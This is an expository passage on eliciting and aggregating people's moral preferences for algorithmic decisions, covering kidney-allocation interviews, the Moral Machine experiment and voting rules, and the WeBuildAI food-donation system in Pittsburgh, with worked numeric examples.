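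Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise converted an attribute before using it. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, reasoning that the suffering was enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, since the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Participants also ignored attributes when the difference between patients seemed small, such as two years on the waiting list. Some had a strict order of importance, and looked at dependants only if the patients would gain a similar number of years. Two said that having children should count only if the children or the patient were young.

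A weighted sum can imitate such rules quite well and still get some choices wrong. Suppose Dan, who would gain 16 years and has waited four years, joins Ana, Ben and Carol, and we ignore how close Carol is to death. Someone picks whoever would gain more years of life if the difference is at least five years, and otherwise picks whoever has waited longer. A weighted sum that gives one point for each year gained and three for each year waited would give Ben 30 points, Dan 28, Ana 23 and Carol 16.

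| Pair | Difference in years gained | Threshold rule | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 8 | Ana | Ben |
| Ana and Carol | 13 | Ana | Ana |
| Ana and Dan | 4 | Dan | Dan |
| Ben and Carol | 5 | Ben | Ben |
| Ben and Dan | 4 | Ben | Ben |
| Carol and Dan | 9 | Dan | Dan |

The two methods agree on five pairs out of six, and no other weights would do better. A weighted sum favors Ben over Dan only if a year of waiting counts for more than two years of life gained, because Ben has waited two years longer and Dan would gain four more years. It favors Ana over Ben only if a year of waiting counts for less than 1.6 years of life gained. The threshold rule produces a cycle, as the majority votes did earlier, but here the cycle is in one person's choices. A researcher who had only the weighted sum would probably treat the choice of Ana over Ben as a mistake.

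Some participants may still have used weighted sums. Four gave the patients points when the choice was hard. When Keswani and colleagues described five ways of deciding, many participants said that adding up weights was closest to what they did, although none could give precise weights. The researchers acknowledge that people may also have relied on considerations they didn't mention, so their explanations may be simpler than their actual thinking.

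Keswani and colleagues recommend a separate model for each person, with room for that person's own rules. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) developed models of this general kind in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. The models learn from pairwise comparisons how a person processes each attribute, then combine the results with a fixed formula such as Bradley-Terry. A model could learn, for example, that someone treats two dependants the same as one. Cousins and colleagues report that, in a kidney task, their models predicted choices at least as accurately as earlier models. The approach is promising, but as the table above shows, a model can predict someone's choices without following the steps that person took.

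Individual models also need many answers from each person. McElfresh and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 100 people, using 20 answers from each, then predicted the group's answers by drawing one of these models at random for each prediction. This worked less well than a single difference-based model fitted to everybody. A hospital with one kidney also has to make one decision, so somebody must combine the individual models even if they are accurate.

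### Changing one's mind

Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds about whether an attribute should count. One said weekly work hours shouldn't matter, but then used them when choosing between two patients, as a sign of how good life would be after the operation. Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said more information about the patients could change their answers.

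Keswani and colleagues see this as learning. Many people have never thought about who should get a kidney, so they form a view while answering. If so, the first answers in a survey are the least reliable, and people need time to reflect before a survey records their preferences. The researchers suggest adding short discussions to surveys. For rules that affect everyone, they point to citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group meets to discuss a question and tries to agree on an answer.

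Discussion also has risks, because an interviewer who asks why dependants matter may lead someone to invent a reason or drop a view that was hard to put into words. Twenty interviews can't show whether the changed opinions would last, and nobody has yet reported asking these participants again a month later. An assembly also costs far more than an online survey, but the expense seems justified for a rule that could decide thousands of transplants.

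The participants had mixed feelings about letting a computer choose. Thirteen thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted people to use it cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One looked forward to following a fair program's answer without feeling guilty, while another feared that a program would overlook the value of a person's life.

### Letting the algorithm choose the questions

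Repeated questions and individual models both make surveys longer. Active learning can shorten them by having an algorithm use the answers so far to choose the next question. Suppose a participant picks Ben over Ana. Under a weighted-sum model, a year of waiting must then count for more than 1.6 years of life gained. Any such weight favours Dan over Ana, so asking about that pair would not narrow the range. Asking about Ben and Dan would, because a weight above 2 favours Ben and a lower one favours Dan.

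Now suppose the participant follows the threshold rule and picks Ana over Ben. The algorithm calculates that the weight is below 1.6 and skips the choice between Ben and Dan, since any such weight favours Dan. It presents Ana and Dan instead, and the participant picks Dan, which puts the weight between 1.33 and 1.6. The two answers are consistent with each other, but the participant would have chosen Ben over Dan, so the skipped question would have revealed the algorithm's mistake.

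*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) examined such problems with 50 simulated participants per test, each asked up to 50 questions. It compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. One method asks about the pair for which the current model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks how probable different sets of weights are and asks the question whose answer should give the most information about them.

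The Bayesian method worked well with noisy answers to close calls, the kind of instability that Boerstler and colleagues found most clearly. It needed fewer questions than random selection even when the noise was large. When there were only five attributes, it also recovered after a change of mind, usually overtaking random selection within 20 more questions.

When there were ten attributes and preferences changed after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to suit the old preferences, and the old answers continued to affect which questions came next. For the participant who changed position on work hours, an algorithm that had already estimated that hours didn't matter would be unlikely to select more questions about them.

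Active learning also lost most or all of its advantage over random questions when the simulated participants used simple if-then rules but the algorithm assumed a weighted sum, when they considered attributes the algorithm didn't know about, or when their weights varied substantially from one question to the next. In most of these cases, it still did no worse than random questions.

Some of these problems have technical remedies. An algorithm can ignore the first few answers or give recent ones more weight, and allow for threshold rules as well as weighted sums. Keswani and colleagues point out that most of these remedies require designers to know in advance what kind of problem to expect. Simulated people who change their minds once, at a set moment, are much simpler than real ones. Until someone runs the comparison with real participants, mixing in some random and repeated questions would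 be sensible, because they can reveal a change of mind or a wrong assumption.

### Telling values from mistakes

The person who chose Ana over Ben, Ben over Dan and Dan over Ana could have followed the threshold rule exactly. They could also have meant to count each year of waiting as three years of life and slipped when choosing Ana over Ben. Or they might have meant to count it as one and a half years and slipped when choosing Ben over Dan. All three explanations fit the answers, but they differ on which patient the person really thinks should come first.

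Asking again would help with a random slip, which the person would probably correct on another day, but not with a steady bias. Someone who believes that age in itself shouldn't count might still favor Ana, who is 30, over Ben, who is 50, every time, and so get a perfect score for stability.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* how general this identification problem is. A choice depends on a person's values and how they turn those values into a decision, including any errors, but researchers see only the choice. Someone who always picks the lighter drinker may value sobriety and choose accordingly. In principle, they could also favour heavy drinkers and always choose the opposite of what they want, or have no view and pick the smaller number out of habit. All these explanations predict the same future choices,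 so more answers of the same kind can't distinguish between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour, as scientists often do with rival explanations, is not enough to identify the sensible one, because some absurd explanations are about as simple or simpler. They concluded that researchers need assumptions about what people value or what counts as an error, and that observing behaviour cannot supply these assumptions.

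Researchers running kidney surveys needn't worry much about people who always choose the opposite of what they want, because ordinary knowledge of human beings rules that out. But answers can still misrepresent what people want in milder ways, and the proposed remedies rely on assumptions. A researcher who repeats a question and keeps the most common answer assumes that the exceptions were errors. One who gives people time to reflect assumes that the later answer is better. Offering a coin flip gives people another way to express themselves, but McElfresh and colleagues still needed a model to interpret the coin flips.

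These assumptions can be moral ones. The participant who came to use work hours stated a principle, then departed from it in a particular case. Keswani and colleagues treat this as a person learning what they think, but it could also be a lapse from a principle the person was right to hold. Suppose someone instead said race shouldn't matter, then consistently favoured patients of one race. Almost everyone would trust the stated principle and call the choices biased. Both people said one thing and chose another, so the pattern of answers can't justify treating them differently.

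## The Moral Machine: millions of votes on who should be spared

The kidney surveys each questioned a few hundred people at most. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016, drew about 2.3 million. The scarce resource is safety, because a driverless car's brakes have failed, somebody is going to die, and the visitor decides whom the car should spare.

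### Thirteen crashes per session

Visitors judged 13 dilemmas in a session, as Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Moral Machine experiment*. In each, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. The software drew the characters from a set of 20 that included a baby, an elderly woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

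Each session had thirteen dilemmas: two for each of six attributes (species, number of characters, age, sex, fitness and social status) and one that was entirely random. The software also randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. As a result, a preference for children, for example, could not arise merely because the children happened to be crossing on a green light.

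The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each attribute, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often players spared characters who had it than characters who had the opposite, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the difference of 0.49 for youth means players spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%. The preference for staying on course over swerving was only 0.06, or 53% to 47%.

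Players' two strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer, followed by sparing the young. Their next strongest were for sparing people who crossed legally and people of higher status. Players also favoured fit people, women and pedestrians, but less strongly. When Awad and colleagues compared single characters, players spared the baby most often, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they spared the criminal less often than the dog.

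### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their preferences were.

| Cluster | Includes | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Reference point for the other two rows |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for higher status |
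| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, higher status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

These are differences of degree, and all three clusters agreed closely on how much weight to give to crossing legally and to sparing pedestrians. Players' individual characteristics mattered little. Among the 492,921 players who answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, no subgroup reversed any of the nine preferences.

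Some national differences seem to reflect people's circumstances more than their considered moral views. Players from countries with larger gaps between rich and poor favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues suggest that regularly encountering inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, an algorithm trained on those answers would treat an existing injustice as a moral value.

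### From answers to a decision procedure

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million comparisons made by 1.3 million people on the same website to build a program that could decide new dilemmas. After the answers are collected, the program works in three steps.

1. The program fits a model to each voter. It describes every outcome by 23 numbers, which include a count of each type of character, the total number of characters, and whether they are passengers or crossing legally. The voter's model gives each number a weight, and the weighted sum is the outcome's value to that voter.
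2. It averages all the voters' weights to make a single model. A car about to crash has a split second to decide, too little time to consult 1.3 million models.
3. When a new dilemma arises, it uses the averaged model to work out how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner.

The voters' models are Thurstone-Mosteller models, which are closely related to Bradley-Terry. Each outcome's value is drawn at random from a bell curve centered on its weighted sum, so a voter usually but not always picks the outcome with the higher sum.

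Freedman and colleagues let moral weights decide only between equally large sets of transplants. In the program by Noothigattu and colleagues, the number of deaths is one of 23 weighted factors, so the others can override it, and the car may kill two people to spare one. They intended the program only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law does not settle what to do.

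### An election with three modelled voters

Suppose a car must hit one child, two adults or three elderly people. Three modelled voters assign harm points to each death, and each prefers the outcome with the fewest points. For simplicity, this example leaves out the random variation.

| | Points per child | Points per adult | Points per elderly person | Hit one child | Hit two adults | Hit three elderly people |
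|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Voter 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 3.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 3.67 | 3.33 | 4.00 |

Under the Borda count, hitting the two adults gets four points, hitting the three elderly people gets three and hitting the child gets two. Hitting the two adults also wins under the averaged model, the shortcut for the election, because its average harm of 3.33 is the lowest.

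They can also disagree. If we multiply all of Voter 1's points by five, Voter 1's ranking stays the same, so the Borda winner doesn't change. But the averages become 10.33 for the child, 8.67 for the adults and 8.00 for the elderly people, and the car now hits the three elderly people, as Voter 1 wanted.

As with Bradley-Terry scores, Voter 1's larger weights reflect more consistent answers and don't show that Voter 1 cares more. The model predicts that a voter will choose the less harmful of two outcomes 84% of the time when they are one point apart, and almost always when they are five points apart. Averaging therefore gives extra influence to people who follow a rigid rule. Noothigattu and colleagues criticise Freedman's team for treating scores estimated from choices as measures of benefit to society, but a similar criticism applies to their own average.

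### Swap-dominance, and why the voting rules agree

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that a designer's choice of voting rule hardly matters with their averaged model, even though different rules often elect different winners from the same ballots. The proof relies on a relation they call swap-dominance.

Outcome A swap-dominates outcome B if, for every complete ranking that places A above B, at least as many voters hold that ranking as hold the same ranking with only A and B exchanged.

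The three voters' rankings above fail this test. Voter 2 would rather hit the child than the adults, and the adults than the elderly people. No voter has the same ranking with the child and the adults swapped, so hitting the adults does not swap-dominate hitting the child. As expected, the voting rules give different results. The Borda count selects hitting the adults, while a rule that counts only first choices produces a three-way tie.

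The averaged model uses one set of weights to represent everybody, and the rankings vary only because of random noise, which follows the same bell curve for every outcome. If one outcome has a better average score than another, any ranking that places it higher is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. The outcome with the best average score therefore swap-dominates all the others.

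Most familiar voting rules must elect such an outcome, at least in a tie, because they treat all outcomes alike and never penalise an outcome when voters move it up. Suppose A swap-dominates B but such a rule elects B and not A. For each ranking that puts A above B, count how many more voters chose it than chose the same ranking with A and B exchanged, and exchange A and B on that many of its ballots. B has only moved up and A has only moved down, so B should still win and A should still lose. But the new set of ballots is the same as the old one with the names A and B exchanged, so a rule that treats outcomes alike must now elect A. This is a contradiction, so no such rule can elect B and leave out A.

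The car's software can therefore pick the outcome with the best average score without holding an election. With the Borda count, removing a losing outcome also can't change the winner, unlike in the earlier example, where the kidney went to Ana instead of Ben after Carol left. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the result to other notions of dominance, including one based on majority preference, and found that they select the same outcome.

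The theorem applies after averaging has already removed the disagreement that makes voting rules diverge. Noothigattu and colleagues mention the alternative of summarising the voters with several models instead of one. This would preserve more of the disagreement, but the theorem would not cover it. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises in its title the larger question of whether an average can fairly override a minority.

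### What the 98% measures

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaged model on 3,000 dilemmas and report an accuracy of 98.2% with two possible outcomes, falling to 95.1% with ten. Accuracy here means how often the averaged model chose the Borda winner among the individual voters' models, which the researchers estimated by sampling. The shortcut in step 2 therefore loses little accuracy, but the test doesn't show whether the program chooses what 1.3 million real people would choose. The researchers say they couldn't test that, because nobody knows how those people would vote on a new dilemma.

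The models of individual voters may be inaccurate, because each has 23 weights to estimate and voters supplied only about 14 comparisons each on average. In a simulation with invented voters and 20 attributes, even 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner only 74.6% of the time, and 100 comparisons raised this to 88.2%. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem but expect much of the error to cancel out across so many voters. They also cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another, and an application to food donations in which a few dozen people each answered many more questions.

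### Who played

Participants found the site and chose to play, so they were not a representative sample. Of the about 586,000 who gave their details, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers should not treat the data as "the final word on societal preferences", but they give three reasons to take it seriously. The clusters match cultural groupings that other researchers had already found. Economic differences between countries, such as prosperity, help to predict their players' answers. And when the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population's sex, age, income and education, the preferences kept their direction and order, except for the weak one about passengers and pedestrians. The reweighting is somewhat reassuring, but it can't correct for other differences between people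 who chose to take part and those who didn't.

An open website also has a security problem if its answers will determine how real cars behave. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* says that nobody should be able to gain by lying about their preferences or voting several times. A carmaker, for example, would have an interest in votes that spare passengers.

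### When people may refuse to choose

Players could not answer that the car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this omission created much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should be programmed, with a separate question for each attribute. About half of the participants had to choose a group to save, while the others could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally.

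Among those who had to choose, 87.7% said the car should save women over men, but among those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% said it should treat men and women equally. About 80% of the latter group said the same of children and elderly people. Equal treatment was their most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer. McElfresh and colleagues had found a milder version of this effect with kidneys, where many people who would have favoured the lighter drinker asked for a coin flip once they could.

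Participants might have liked the third answer only because it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it in a second study, with 843 Americans, to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. In a third study, with 993 Americans, 89.9% would rather allow cars on the road that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, than cars that also considered personal features.

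Bigman and Gray argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars programmed with that bias.

Awad and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording because "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally" sounds much better than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", although both describe the same car. They pointed out that the second study's more neutral wording lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

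They also had their own unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, players could set a slider for each attribute to show how much it should count, and the midpoint meant it should not count. The final slider positions of 585,531 players divide the attributes as follows.

| Attribute | Preference in the dilemmas | Most common slider answer |
|---|---|---|
| Species, number, age, legal crossing | Strong | Not equality |
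| Sex, fitness, passenger or pedestrian, stay or swerve | Weak | Equality |
| Social status | Clear preference for higher status | Equality |

Status is the only attribute on which the players' choices clearly contradict what they said they wanted. Awad and colleagues concede that players would probably be unhappy if a car acted on that bias.

The sliders are good evidence, but each started at a position estimated from the player's own choices, which may have pulled the final answers towards those choices. The pattern held among players who moved the slider in question, though the starting position could still have influenced them, because people who adjust an answer often adjust it too little.

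The two data sets agree on more than the exchange suggests. Most people don't want a car to consider sex, fitness or status, and most want it to save more lives. Age remains in dispute, since the slider responses favour the young and Bigman and Gray's participants mostly chose equality. The agreement on status is awkward for Noothigattu's program, which learned from the forced choices and counts homeless people and executives as separate types of character. Its weights therefore reflect any bias about status in those choices.

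### Advice to policymakers, or a program for cars

Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers should know what the public expects, not that cars should obey the results. A government that gives children no special priority, for example, will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a driverless car sacrifices a child. The researchers write that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of policy, and they state in the supplement that they don't endorse valuing any human above another.

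Germany had already made that decision. Its transport minister appointed an ethics commission, led by a former constitutional judge, whose members included philosophers, engineers, car industry executives and a Catholic bishop. The commission published 20 rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Rule 9 says that when an accident is unavoidable, the car must not treat people differently because of personal features such as their age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. In August 2017 the government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's summary, *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

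Rule 9 contradicts one of the strongest preferences on the Moral Machine. The commission based it on the principle that protecting each individual takes precedence over adding up benefits, not on a survey, so a larger survey would not refute it. In Rule 8, the commission adds that nobody can program a decision between one human life and another in a way that is ethically beyond question, because so much depends on the particular situation. Such decisions would also need information that cars lack. Awad and colleagues admit that their dilemmas unrealistically assumed that the car knew exactly who everyone was and who would die.

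A designer could still combine the two approaches. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to add ethical or legal principles to their program over time and let voters decide only what the principles leave open. Under rule 9, the designer would remove age, sex and fitness from the 23 numbers before fitting any weights. Voters would have far less to decide, but they could still influence how much it matters whether someone is crossing legally. The resulting car would resemble the one that most participants preferred in Bigman and Gray's third study.

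### What the newer studies ask

The instruction "treat people equally" is ambiguous for a car. A car that always stays in its lane and a car that chooses by lottery which group to spare both ignore sex, but only the lottery gives everyone the same chance of survival. Paulo and Bigman address this ambiguity in a follow-up to the 2020 studies and propose replacing equality with impartiality.

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) widens the choice in another way. In the study, 31 people judged moral dilemmas, not taken from the Moral Machine, in two formats. One offered the usual two options, and the other added a compromise and an option that reframed the problem. Only five people judged each dilemma, so the study is weak evidence of what the public wants, but it does test the assumption that two options are enough.

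Researchers now also use the 2018 averages to evaluate artificial intelligence. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 10,000 such dilemmas to language models and scored each model by the distance between its nine preferences and those of the human players. On this measure, a model that ignored sex and status would, other things being equal, count as less aligned with human values than one that favoured women and executives as much as the players did. Yet when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an answer, nearly everyone wanted cars to ignore sex, and the Moral Machine's players most often set their sliders to give status no weight.

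## Food donations in Pittsburgh: stakeholders build and vote through their own models

In Pittsburgh, researchers asked people who give, carry, receive and direct donated food to build the rule for allocating it. These participants had a stake in the decisions, unlike the people who played the Moral Machine. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit that takes calls from shops and other donors with food close to its expiry date. For each donation it picks one organisation, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and posts the trip on an app so that a volunteer can drive the food there.

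Employees called dispatchers choose which organisation receives each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher handles more than 100. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, found that 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Nobody had planned this; dispatchers often chose organisations that were convenient or that they remembered from recent days. Always choosing the nearest organisation would save volunteers time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so those areas would get more of the food. Choosing by need could mean longer drives and more work to find drivers. The staff were unsure how to balance distance and need, which made them open to asking everyone involved.

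### Who took part, and what they could consider

The project had 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. All but one were white. Over a year, the researchers held up to five individual sessions with each participant, as well as a workshop. Fifteen participants completed all the individual sessions.

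The clients who eat the food did not take part. 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues reasoned that most clients know little about how the food reaches them. Staff at the pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. Asking staff is a reasonable way to learn about logistics, but clients surely know more than anyone else about how a missed delivery affects them.

The researchers took the factors from an earlier study of what the stakeholders considered fair, keeping those that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. There were eight:

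- travel time from donor to recipient
- number of clients the organisation serves
- access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- median household income there
- poverty rate there
- weeks since the organisation's last donation
- donations it received in the last three months
- type of donation (common, such as bread, or uncommon, such as meat)

They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have indicated clients' race, sex or age. Three of the factors are proxies that describe a neighbourhood rather than the people who come for food. One participant worked at a pantry that served 500 clients a month in a neighbourhood with a 5% poverty rate. A model that favours poor neighbourhoods would rank this pantry low, even though people who rely on a food pantry are probably not typical of their area.

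### Learned models and hand-written rules

In the first session, participants answered 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons between randomly generated recipients and explained their thinking aloud. The researchers fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model to each person's answers, as Noothigattu and colleagues had done for the Moral Machine. They also tried neural networks and decision trees, but a simple weighted sum predicted the answers best.

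In the second session, participants wrote their own rule by assigning points to each factor, then tried it on a few comparisons and adjusted it. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned model. Finally, the researchers showed each person both models as graphs, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y", along with every test case on which the models disagreed with each other or with the person.

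Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. For the 14 people with complete results, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of 50 new answers, compared with 78% for the hand-written rules. Accuracy varied widely, and one volunteer's learned model predicted only 56%. The comparison also gave the learned models an advantage, because many participants had built them last, after writing a rule had helped them settle their views.

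Four of the five who preferred their own rule said the learned model had included patterns they disagreed with, such as giving more and more weight to larger organisations. The fifth, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose his own rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his own case-by-case choices.

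One employee faced the same conflict but chose the learned model. Her written rule favoured poor areas, while her answers to the comparisons favoured short trips, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She found the rule appealing but said that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Neither person made an obvious mistake. Participants here could compare their principles with their choices and decide which expressed their real view, whereas researchers in the kidney interviews had to guess.

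### How many votes each group gets

All but one participant thought a person's influence should depend on their role. Lee and colleagues averaged the participants' proposals and divided 100 votes accordingly.

| Group | Votes | Models | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |

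Participants gave the staff the most voting power because they run the operation and see all of it. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or tied for last, since donors' part ends when the food leaves the building. Participants based these rankings on knowledge and involvement. Ranking groups by how much they had to lose would have put the clients, who had no votes, first.

To see how much this matters, suppose a carload of bread could go to a shelter, a pantry or an after-school club.

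| | Minutes away | Poverty rate | Weeks since last donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 10 | 20% | 6 |
| Pantry | 15 | 30% | 4 |
| Club | 40 | 50% | 8 |

Three stakeholders' models score each possible recipient of a donation. The employee's model subtracts two points per minute of travel and adds one point per percentage point of poverty and five per week since the last donation. The recipient organisation's model subtracts one point per minute and adds three per percentage point of poverty and one per week. The volunteer's model subtracts one point per minute and adds one per percentage point of poverty and ten per week.

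| Model | Shelter | Pantry | Club | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 30 | 20 | 10 | Shelter, pantry, club |
| Recipient organisation | 56 | 79 | 118 | Club, pantry, shelter |
| Volunteer | 70 | 55 | 90 | Club, shelter, pantry |

The Borda count uses only the rankings. If each model has one vote, the club gets four points, the shelter three and the pantry two, so the bread goes to the club. If the models instead have their groups' 46, 24 and 19 votes, the shelter gets 111 points (46 × 2 + 19 × 1), the club 86 and the pantry 70. Even if all 11 donor votes went to the recipient organisation's ranking, the shelter would still win by 111 to 108, although three of the four groups would have preferred the club.

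In the real system, every model ranks all the available organisations, and the program shows a dispatcher the top twelve. The dispatcher sees each organisation's Borda score, its average rank in each stakeholder group and the factors on which it stands out, then makes the final decision. The top twelve often left out every group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices.

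### Why the Borda count suits imperfect models

The car program by Noothigattu and colleagues averaged its voters' models into one, and most voting rules then gave the same answer. The Pittsburgh program had only 23 voters and no need for a split-second decision, so it could count a separate vote from each person's model, which made the choice of voting rule matter again. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) looked for a rule that would usually give the same result from predicted rankings as from the voters' true ones.

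They assumed that each predicted ranking varies randomly around the voter's true ranking according to the Mallows model. The probability of a prediction is proportional to φ^*d*, where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of error, so larger errors are less likely. With three recipients and φ = 0.5, the program predicts the whole ranking correctly 38% of the time and reverses it 5% of the time.

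Kahng and colleagues proved that if one option's average Borda score is far enough above another's, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Swapping two adjacent options on one ballot changes each option's score by only one point, and errors on different ballots tend to cancel out.

Rules that follow the majority in each pair lack this protection. Suppose 100 voters rank ten recipients. Fifty-five rank the club first and the shelter second, while 45 rank the shelter first and the club last, so the club beats the shelter by 55 to 45. If the models swap neighbouring options 20% of the time, 11 of the 55 ballots will wrongly put the shelter above the club. Almost none of the other 45 will change, because they rank the two nine places apart. The shelter now wins by 56 to 44, and adding voters makes the wrong result more certain.

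The Borda count gives the shelter 845 points and the club 495 on the true ballots, so prediction errors are unlikely to change the winner. Robustness in this sense means that the rule picks the same winner with and without errors. But most voters preferred the club, so someone who believes in majority rule would still call the result wrong.

The theorem also assumes that errors are random and votes are equal. If the learned models all reward size when their owners think it irrelevant, the errors lean the same way, so adding voters won't cancel them. The three employees share 46 votes, so a bad model of one employee also does far more damage than a bad model of one donor. The Borda count's advantage also depends on the test. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) measures how far a rule's winner can fall short of the option with the greatest total benefit. It proves the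 same upper limit on that shortfall for the Borda count as for Copeland's method, one of the majority-based rules that Kahng and colleagues found fragile.

### The test on 1,760 past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the 23 models on donations that 412 Food Rescue handled between March and August 2018 and compared the results with the dispatchers' choices.

| | Dispatchers | Stakeholders' models |
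|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index (0 = equal, 100 = all to one) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income there | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Food was spread much more evenly, while the shift towards poorer areas was modest. Trips became slightly shorter, although staff had worried that fairness would take more of volunteers' time. Spreading donations evenly is easy by itself, since choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. The models combined a fairly even spread with shorter trips and recipients in somewhat greater need.

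Some of the advantage may disappear in practice. The simulation excluded organisations that were closed or didn't take that type of food, but a dispatcher also has to reach someone who will accept the donation. The test also didn't include a rule written by the researchers or staff alone. Any sensible score for distance, need and time since the last donation might have done as well, so the results support using an algorithm more than building it by vote.

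### Trust, and what the staff learned about themselves

The case for voting rests more on how people responded to it. All participants said that including several groups made the algorithm and the organisation seem fairer and more trustworthy, and eight came to see 412 Food Rescue more favourably. Some had discovered how hard the decisions were. But the participants had volunteered and were talking to the researchers who built the system. One donor said he considered it fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, a reason that a pantry client who never met them would not have.

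Openness also reduced one volunteer's trust in the organisation. She saw that the staff gave little weight to income, poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair.

The staff learned that they disagreed among themselves. Some favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones, and they weighted poverty and income differently, so a donation's destination could depend on who was on duty. Some volunteers cared mainly about short drives, as the staff had assumed, but others gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee wondered whether she had been hearing only from the people who complained.

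Agreement was easier to reach on food donations than it would be on organs. Every participant favoured poorer areas and areas with worse access to food, and they differed mainly in how strongly. A pantry that misses one donation also moves up the list for the next, while a patient who misses a kidney may die before another is available. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the method would work among people with polarised views.

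### What became of the system

The researchers connected their tool to 412 Food Rescue's customer database, but participants tried it on a researcher's laptop. Lee and colleagues described deployment in the field as their next step. No published results from daily use seem to have followed. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, team member Procaccia (2026) still presents only the test on past donations.

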